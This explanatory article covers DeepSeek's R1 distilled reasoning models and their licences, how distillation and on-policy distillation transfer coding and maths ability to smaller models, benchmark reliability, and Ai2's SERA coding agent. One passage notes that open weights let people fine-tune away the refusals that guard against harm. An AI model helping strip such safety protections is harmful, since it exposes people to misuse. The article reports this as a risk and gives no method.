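# Open-weight distilled reasoning models and the spread of advanced coding ability to smaller and cheaper systems

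## What is a distilled reasoning model, and what does releasing its weights permit?

A distilled reasoning model is a language model that learned to work through problems by training on the output of a larger, more capable model. Researchers call the larger model the teacher, the smaller one the student, and the process distillation. The student usually falls short of its teacher but costs much less to run. Once its developer publishes its weights, anyone can copy, run and change it. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1, together with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, and invited others to distill R1 themselves.

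### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before answering, whereas an ordinary chat model starts its answer at once. The trace sometimes runs to thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this. The model attempted problems with checkable answers and received a reward for each correct one, plus a reward for putting its working between two marker tags.

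Reasoning traces can be odd to read. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes asking one of the distilled models, on release day, for a joke about a pelican and a walrus who run a tea room. It wrote twenty paragraphs of deliberation and then a joke he thought was awful. Such deliberation is much more useful in mathematics and programming, because the model can try an approach, check it and abandon it if it fails.

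Because a trace is just text, anyone with enough traces can train another model to write the same way. This kind of distillation uses supervised fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model to reproduce example texts. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples.

### Total and active parameters

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many parallel sub-networks and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any given token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic a token takes. The total number determines how much memory the machine needs, since the next token may require any of the sub-networks. The six students are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so each has a single parameter count.

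A model's memory requirements limit who can run it. Willison put the full model at over 650GB, while his own computer could handle about 50GB. The 8-billion-parameter student was 8.5GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. A day later he ran the 70-billion-parameter student from a 34GB file, a little under four bits per parameter. This kind of compression, called quantisation, stores each weight at lower precision and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A version of the smallest student was 1.28GB and ran in a web browser.

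### What DeepSeek released

None of the six students is a shrunken R1. Each began as an existing model that another company had already published, either from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family, and DeepSeek trained it further on R1's output. (The naming hid this from some users. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offered the students as different sizes of "deepseek-r1", so a person who asked for the 14-billion version got a modified Qwen.) The model card, the page of documentation that DeepSeek published with the weights, gives the starting points and their original licences:

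| Student | Starting model | Licence of the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama 3.3 |

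DeepSeek released everything under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. The release note from DeepSeek (2025) includes the line "Distill & commercialize freely!", and this permission covers two groups. People who download the weights may use them for distillation to train other language models, according to the model card. Customers who instead buy R1's answers through DeepSeek's paid service ($2.19 per million output tokens at launch) are bound by the service's terms of use. DeepSeek changed those terms to let customers train models on the answers, which providers of closed models commonly forbid.

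### Open weights, open source and access through a service

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host's. The provider keeps the weights and can inspect or refuse requests, cut off customers, or retire the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those controls once others have downloaded copies. If DeepSeek took down its download pages, every existing copy of R1 would still work.

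DeepSeek also called R1 "fully open-source", a contested term. R1 does not meet version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open source licences. The definition requires a developer to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Guo and colleagues describe the pre-training data of R1's base model only as 14.8 trillion tokens drawn from web pages and e-books, which is far less detail than the definition requires. The OSAI Index, which grades AI releases on their openness, records no datasheet, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information about how the company crawls the web. The accurate term is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download, run and modify the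 parameters, whether or not the data and code are public.

The missing data matters a lot to someone who wants to audit or rebuild the model, but much less to someone who only wants to use it. DeepSeek built its distilled models by fine-tuning other companies' published weights, and it rated the two largest level with o1-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the Open Source Initiative's argument, in its guide to open weights, that such weights limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning".

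### Three licences, and a problem with two of the students

*The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the work. The one condition is that copies keep the copyright and permission notice.

The *Apache License 2.0*, as reproduced in the SPDX licence catalogue, gives broadly the same freedom with more conditions. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions necessarily infringe, and a user who brings a patent suit over the work loses that patent licence. Anyone who passes on a modified version must mark the changed files and keep the existing notices. They may add their own terms to the modified version if they still meet the Apache licence's conditions.

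Meta releases Llama under its own licence. The terms of *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* require anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". A new model trained with Llama or its outputs must have a name beginning with "Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.3 came out needs separate permission. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, which covers the base of the 8-billion-parameter student, sets the same threshold. An acceptable use policy bans malware, military applications and the removal of safety measures, among many other things. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaches the terms, and they must then delete the weights. The Open Source Initiative objects in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that terms like these discriminate between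 users and restrict what they may do.

Within hours of the release, Willison asked whether DeepSeek could put an MIT licence on a modified Llama. The MIT licence is probably allowed for the four Qwen-based models, since the Apache licence permits new terms on a derivative. It is harder to defend for the two Llama-based models, whose weights are a modified version of Meta's. The MIT licence has no use policy, naming rule or limit on company size, and DeepSeek could hardly grant rights that Meta had never given it. The names also appear to breach Meta's terms. "Llama" comes fourth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but Meta requires it to come first. DeepSeek notes on the model card that both models were "originally licensed" under Meta's terms, but does not say whether those terms still apply.

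Companies label the licences of the Llama-based students differently. DeepSeek's download page for the 70-billion-parameter student has the label "mit", while Unsloth AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-unsloth-bnb-4bit*, a compressed copy of the same model, has the label "llama3.3". NVIDIA's page *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* lists both licences and adds "Built with Llama". A cautious business would do as NVIDIA did, or avoid the issue by picking a Qwen student. The dispute hardly matters for preventing misuse, because a clause against malware restrains only people who worry about a lawsuit from Meta, and people who write malware are unlikely to.

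### Three routes by which a release spreads ability

The most obvious use of the weights is to run the model. DeepSeek's model card gives a one-line command that starts the 32-billion-parameter student as a service split across two processors. The MIT licence also lets anyone with the hardware sell access, so people without a suitable machine can use the model too.

Another route is to train a different base model on the released model's outputs, as DeepSeek did to make its student models. This requires nothing from the teacher's developer beyond the teacher's text, and the new model can have a different architecture, size and owner. Licences have differed widely on this practice. Meta barred licensees of the original Llama 3 from using its outputs to improve any other language model, but by Llama 3.3 it listed distillation among the intended uses, subject to the naming rule.

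The last route is to continue training the weights. The search company Perplexity trained R1 further to remove what it described as Chinese Communist Party censorship, and named the result R1 1776. It then made a smaller version, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, from DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter distilled model. That model therefore combines Meta's pre-training, DeepSeek's fine-tuning on R1's output and Perplexity's revisions, and Perplexity published it so that others could alter it again. The same access also helps people who want to remove refusals that guard against harm. Guo and colleagues warn that a public model is open to "further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections".

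A developer that keeps a model's weights private prevents others from running the model themselves or training it further, unless someone steals the weights. It is much harder to stop people from training other models on its outputs, because a paid service has to give its customers answers.

### What the coding tests measure

Claims about the spread of coding ability rest mostly on test scores, and the tests measure rather different things.

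*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests models on programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A model gets credit for a problem if its program passes every hidden test. Each problem is dated, so testers can count only those published after a model's training data ends. An earlier DeepSeek model did far worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023 than on older ones, which suggests that it had seen the older ones in training.

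A Codeforces rating, like a chess player's Elo rating, places a contestant among the site's human competitors. Jain and colleagues cite a rating of 392 for GPT-4, in the bottom 5 percent. DeepSeek reported 2029 for R1, better than about 96 percent of competitors.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a version of an older benchmark that human reviewers had checked. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that the system under test receives a project's code and a description of a problem from GitHub, and must write a patch that resolves the problem. The system is usually a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until the task is done. The full record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory.

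A contest problem fits on a page and states exactly what the program must do. In a repository, much of the work is finding which of several hundred files is at fault and changing it without breaking the rest. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other, and in DeepSeek's results the two can differ widely. R1 and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, share the same base. R1 had a Codeforces rating of 2029 against V3's 1134, but on SWE-bench Verified it solved 49.2% of tasks against V3's 42.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model that wrote no long traces, had a Codeforces rating of only 717 but solved 50.8% of the repository tasks, slightly more than R1.

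Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because repository tasks take a long time to check, which slows training. In the model card, DeepSeek reports LiveCodeBench and Codeforces results for the six distilled models, but no SWE-bench score. The release was therefore good evidence that distillation can transfer contest skill to a small model, but no evidence either way about how well such a model works on a real codebase.

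*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI abandoned a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, or about one task in six across the whole benchmark. It also found that models had trained on the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but after a further audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

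A difference of two or three points on such a test therefore means very little, but larger differences are still informative. The Steel.dev leaderboard lists newer open-weight models with scores from 70.7% (NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra) to 77.6% (Thinking Machines' Inkling), compared with R1's 49.2%. Leaked answers may explain some of that rise, but probably not most of it.

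## How does distillation put reasoning into a smaller model?

DeepSeek's six student models learned to reason by predicting, one token at a time, text that a stronger teacher model had already written. During this training, they did not attempt problems themselves or receive rewards for right answers. DeepSeek had already done the compute-intensive work of training the teacher and selecting its best solutions.

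### How DeepSeek trained the teacher

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model fresh from pre-training, and applied reinforcement learning to it without showing it any worked solutions first. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program then compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against test cases. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

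advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely.

After 10,400 steps, this model, called R1-Zero, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. But they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-argument. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

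1. It collected a few thousand correct R1-Zero solutions, used human annotators and another model to rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. It added general-purpose examples and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection, about 800,000 samples.
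4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness near the end.

DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the stage 3 collection it had made for R1. An unfinished version of R1 wrote the reasoning samples in that collection, and many of the other samples came from the training data of the V3 chat model, so it is slightly imprecise to say that the students learned from R1's output.

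### What the 800,000 samples contain

About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning problems with worked solutions, and most of those are mathematics or code. DeepSeek gives this breakdown:

| Domain | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
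| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Multiplying the totals gives about 4.3 billion tokens, a little over a third of them code. V3-Base was pre-trained on about 3,400 times as much text. A model could hardly learn mathematics and programming from scratch on so little data. More likely, the student models already had most of the knowledge, and the samples taught them to reason with it at length, checking their work and trying again.

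DeepSeek fine-tuned each student for two to three epochs (complete passes through the data) on samples of up to 32,768 tokens. It did not follow this with reinforcement learning, which it expected "could substantially boost model performance" but left to other researchers.

### The loss, on a short example

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

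L = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token the teacher wrote, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token. The loss would be zero if the student assigned every token a probability of 1.

Take an invented case. The prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the teacher's trace at one point reads "Wait, empty list", because the obvious code crashes when there are no numbers. Treat this as four tokens:

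| Teacher's token | Student's probability before training | −log p | Probability after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| , | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| empty | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| list | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 4.76 | | 2.00 |

Nearly two thirds of the initial loss comes from "Wait", because the student rarely stopped to question an earlier step. It could already punctuate, and it could more or less guess "list" after "empty". Training pushes on each token in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 for "Wait" and 0.05 for the comma. Over hundreds of thousands of traces, the student learns to interrupt itself, and something about when to do so.

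The formula has no term for correctness, so the student would learn from a wrong solution just as effectively as from a right one. DeepSeek therefore discarded the wrong solutions before training.

### What the students scored

DeepSeek reported these results for the students, R1 and two closed chat models of the time:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
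| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 38.9 | 717 |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's score on contest problems with about a twentieth of the total parameters. The smallest student was much more uneven, beating both chat models at contest mathematics but solving only about half as many LiveCodeBench problems as GPT-4o. Going from 32 to 70 billion parameters brought little further improvement, but those two students started from different companies' models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

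DeepSeek's results for intermediate versions of R1 allow a cleaner comparison. After stage 3, V3-Base had trained on the same 800,000 samples as the students but had not yet gone through the final reinforcement learning. It scored 64.6 on LiveCodeBench and 1746 on Codeforces, against 57.2 and 1691 for the 32-billion-parameter student. Most of the student's gap to R1 on Codeforces therefore comes from the last stage, which the student never had, while most of the gap on LiveCodeBench existed before that stage. Given these different results, and a Codeforces figure based on only ten contests, it would be rash to pick one explanation.

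These scores are now out of date. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later DeepSeek student with only 8 billion parameters, scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1.

### What the student saves

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 NVIDIA H800 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour). Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same processors, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This total excludes the pre-training of V3-Base and some trial runs on a smaller model.

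DeepSeek doesn't report GPU-hours for the students, but a rough estimate is possible. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so three passes over 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. An H800 running at around 40% of its peak speed would need about 1,700 hours, at a cost of about $3,400. The true cost could easily be double, since this estimate ignores the extra work that long texts require, but it would still be only 2 or 3% of what R1 cost.

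The saving from distillation depends on someone else having paid to train the teacher and the starting model. DeepSeek paid to train R1, Alibaba and Meta paid to pre-train Qwen and Llama, and all three companies released the weights.

### Why imitation can beat reinforcement learning on a small model

An alternative is to skip the teacher and train the small model with the same reinforcement learning that produced R1. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model for its 32-billion-parameter student. It trained the model on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.6 and 57.2 for the distilled version.

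Still smaller models did worse. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek found that answers got longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve. A different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, did better, scoring 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. That was still far below the 55.5% scored by the distilled 7-billion-parameter student.

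How GRPO calculates advantages explains part of this. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This will often happen when a weak model faces hard problems. Distillation gives the model a teacher's correct solution, which it might never have found by itself.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model already does. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. Each original model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the study checked which token the trained version would have chosen at every position. Their top choices differed at only 1 to 4% of positions. At nearly all of those, the trained version's choice was already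 among the original's top five, and on average it ranked about second.

Akgül and colleagues then let the original model write again but swapped in the trained version's choice wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained version's accuracy exactly, which is expected because correcting every disagreement produces the text the trained version would have written. The more informative findings are that few corrections were needed and that random substitutions did not help.

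If that picture is right, reinforcement learning will struggle to teach a small model a habit that it almost never shows. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found just such habits. In May 2025 they collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on them for five epochs. They did not even remove the wrong solutions, which made up about 15% of the set. The training took under three hours on 16 processors. They then compared the result with the best public models that other groups had made from the same starting point by reinforcement learning alone:

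| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 (%) | HMMT February 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 60.0 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 13.8 | 48.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 20.9 | 57.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 5.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (untrained) | – | 16.8 | 1.9 | 34.9 |

HMMT is another high-school mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The distilled model was trained on old AIME papers, but familiarity with the format is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the model also led on HMMT and some of the rival training sets included old AIME problems too. On the science questions, it was barely ahead of the best rival.

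Hu and colleagues attribute the result to what they call flexible reasoning. The distilled model constantly used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. The untrained model hardly ever used them, and reinforcement learning did little to change this. DAPO-32B, which was trained that way, set out numbered steps and followed them to the end.

Hu and colleagues blocked the distilled model from writing these words to see whether the words themselves mattered. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, about the same as DAPO-32B's. The model had evidently learned more than a list of words, because it found other ways to change its approach and sometimes switched into Chinese to write that there might be a better method.

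They also used GPT-4o to count changes of approach and self-checks, and models with more of these scored higher. That correlation is weaker evidence, since the distilled model's answers were also much longer and had more room for both. But length alone does not explain the scores, since Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote longer AIME answers than DAPO-32B and did worse.

None of these tests involved programming, so the best evidence here for code is DeepSeek's own 17-point gap on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning is also still necessary, because R1 would not exist without it. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to give a small model reasoning ability, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

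### On-policy distillation: the student writes and the teacher scores

One weakness of fine-tuning on finished solutions is that the student only practises continuing text the teacher wrote, but must continue its own text when it works alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how errors then compound. When the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation absent from its training and diverges further from the teacher. This can happen at many points in a trace of 10,000 tokens.

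In on-policy distillation, the student model, rather than the teacher, generates the attempts at problems used for training. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like reinforcement learning, this method uses the student's own attempts, but it gives feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end.

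The quantity to minimise at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from student to teacher:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student(v) × log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the student favours tokens that the teacher would avoid. To return to the function that finds the largest number, suppose the student has reached the point where it could start writing code, and that only three next tokens are possible:

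| Next token | Student | Teacher | log (teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.25 |
| for | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 |

The divergence here is 0.81. The last column works as a reward for whichever token the student writes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes this reward as positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative otherwise. The average of the three rewards, weighted by how often the student picks each token, is −0.81, which is the divergence with its sign reversed. A trainer can therefore score only the tokens the student wrote and still, on average, move the student toward the teacher.

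Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, with 235 billion parameters, penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have penalised every token in the attempt equally.

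On-policy distillation can reward only tokens that the student writes. In the example, the student writes "Wait" one time in twenty, which is often enough to learn from. If it did so one time in a million, it would almost never receive the large reward. Trainers therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first to introduce new behaviors, then use on-policy distillation to strengthen them.

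### Why it needs the teacher's probabilities

DeepSeek's fine-tuning method needs only text from the teacher. On-policy distillation needs numbers from inside it, and how many depends on the version. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three:

| Version | What the teacher must supply at each position | Numbers for a 10,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | Its probability for every token in the vocabulary | About 1.5 billion |
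| Top-k | Its probabilities for the k tokens that the student rates likeliest | 160,000 if k is 16 |
| Sampled token | Its probability for the one token that the student wrote | 10,000 |

The first figure is based on Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Moving and storing that much data takes a lot of bandwidth and storage, so most trainers use only part of it. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the top-k version with k set to 16, while *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) calls the sampled-token version the most widely adopted.

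Even the version that takes the least compute requires the teacher to score text that another model wrote. A service that returns only answers cannot do this. Returning token probabilities for those answers would not be enough either, because the student needs scores for its own text. A customer of a closed model can buy solutions to imitate, or ask the model to grade whole attempts, but cannot get token-by-token scores unless the provider offers them. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute these scores directly. The teacher processes each attempt in a single pass, which is far quicker than generating it, and the student, which is cheaper to run, generates all the text.

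The teacher and student should normally also divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise their probabilities cannot be matched token by token. This makes families such as Qwen3, which come in many sizes with one shared vocabulary, especially convenient. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to teachers and students from different families.

Outside researchers now do this routinely. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) distils Qwen3 models of 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters into smaller ones, with LiveCodeBench among its tests. The hardware can be modest, as in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), where each run with Qwen3 models used a single NVIDIA H100. LMSYS announced in *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) that users of Miles, a public training program, could train a student on a teacher's scores alone or combine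 them with ordinary rewards. In LMSYS's trial run on one eight-processor machine, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to reason more briefly without getting worse at its tasks.

### From Qwen3 to the models of 2026

Alibaba used distillation to train the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, which it released in 2025 under the Apache licence. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through a long sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The smaller ones went through a shorter process that the Qwen team calls strong-to-weak distillation. Alibaba first fine-tuned them on text from the large models, then used on-policy distillation from the same large models.

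The team tested the shortcut on its 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 after the first step. Reinforcement learning from there raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same point raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. Distillation also increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries, but reinforcement learning did not. That fits Akgül and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mainly improves a model's selection among its existing options.

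Thinking Machines Lab repeated the exercise with the published weights. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had reached 60% through fine-tuning, it got to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching 70% by more fine-tuning, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write the teacher's solutions. The comparison is a little generous, because the lab didn't run the longer fine-tuning and instead extrapolated the computation required from a trend line. The teacher that worked best was Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size as the student.

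By 2026 such same-size teachers had become common. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of published recipes, finds that many developers now use distillation to combine skills as well as to shrink models. Reinforcement learning in one subject tends to erode what a model learned in another. So for V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, then distilled them all into one model, which wrote its own attempts while the specialists scored them. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Usually each question goes to the teacher for its subject, an arrangement that *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out formally.

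Other developers use a model as its own teacher. GLM-5 recovered skills it had lost during training by learning from an earlier version of itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave its Composer 2.5 model a hint about the desired behaviour, then trained it to behave the same way without the hint. *Muted Distillation* (2026) extends on-policy distillation to agents that work over many turns.

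### What R1 had not practised

R1 was a much better teacher for contest programming than for software engineering, which had played little part in its reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, the Codeforces rating rose from 1444 for R1-Zero to 2029 for the finished R1, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 43.2% to 49.2%.

The 800,000 samples included some program repair and web development. These seem to have helped with editing code in several languages, since the score on Aider-Polyglot, which tests this, rose from 25.6% to 44.8% at the stage where DeepSeek added them. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only one point at the same stage. Nearly all the samples were also a single question and answer, so a student model trained on them got very little practice at the many-turn work a coding agent does. For later versions, DeepSeek proposed either making reinforcement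 learning on software engineering tasks more efficient or also applying rejection sampling to them, by letting a model attempt the repairs and training on the attempts that worked.

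## How do small teams build coding systems from released models, and at what cost?

A small team can build a coding agent from two released models. The stronger model works on real repositories, and the team fine-tunes the weaker one on records of that work. In January 2026, five people at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released SERA, an agent they had built this way for a few thousand dollars. DeepSeek had proposed something similar for later versions of R1, but SERA's developers found they could skip checking which attempts had worked. Companies with more money often continue training one released model with reinforcement learning, which costs far more but has produced stronger agents.

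### How SERA's developers made the training data

Earlier methods of producing practice tasks relied on tests. In SWE-smith, a method from 2025, a program inserts a bug that makes some of a repository's tests fail, the teacher repairs it, and the tests run again to confirm the repair. This works only for repositories with good tests, and someone has to set up an environment in which those tests run. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe a method that needs no tests:

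1. They pick a function at random from one of 121 codebases and tell the teacher that there is a problem related to it. The type of problem comes from a list of 51, ranging from state management to code clarity. Nobody has planted a bug, so the teacher explores the code and changes something that fits the description.
2. The teacher writes a pull request based on this first attempt. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with an explanation for the people who must approve it.)
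3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only the pull request to go on, and tries to reproduce the change.
4. A program compares the second patch, P2, with the first, P1, line by line.

The comparison gives a number called line-level recall:

r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

This is the share of the first patch's changed lines that also appear in the second patch. As an invented example, take a function that finds the largest number in a list and begins by setting `best = 0`, which gives the wrong answer if every number is negative. The first patch changes four lines:

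| Change in the first patch | Also in the second patch? |
|---|---|
| Remove `best = 0` | Yes |
| Add `if not items:` | Yes |
| Add `return None` | No, it raises an error instead |
| Add `best = items[0]` | Yes |

Three of the four lines match, so r = 0.75. Adding a comment to the second patch would not change r, because the formula counts only lines from the first patch. Recall can also give good code a low score. A patch that replaced the whole function body with Python's built-in `max` could behave identically but share only the removed line, giving an r of 0.25.

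The instructions in step 1 are vague on purpose. Many real pull requests tidy code or improve documentation rather than fix bugs, and vague prompts lead the teacher to make such changes too.

Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if its recall, r, is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0. In 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, recall correlated very closely with the share of tasks solved. But when they filtered the training data by recall, using up to 7,400 trajectories, student models scored about the same whether the second attempt had to reproduce all, part or none of the first patch. Training on trajectories from the first attempt worked about as well.

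The researchers' explanation is that a student model first has to learn to navigate a codebase and turn an instruction into an edit, and that even a wrong fix can teach those skills. They warn that correctness may matter more once a model has the skills. Checking could also help slightly even at this scale, since their statistical test came fairly close to finding a difference (p = 0.066). They were confident enough in the result to train their best model without filtering by recall.

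### What SERA scored

The student was Qwen3-32B. The amount of text that it can hold at once, called its context, matters a lot for an agent, because the context has to fit every file the agent has opened and every command result it has seen. Shen and colleagues therefore report SWE-bench Verified scores at two context lengths, about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens:

| Model | 32K context (%) | 64K context (%) |
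|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 24.4 | – |
| SERA-32B, taught by GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6 | 51.7 |
| SERA-32B, taught by GLM-4.6 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| Devstral-Small-2 (24 billion parameters) | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion) | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.6 (357 billion) | 60.8 | – |

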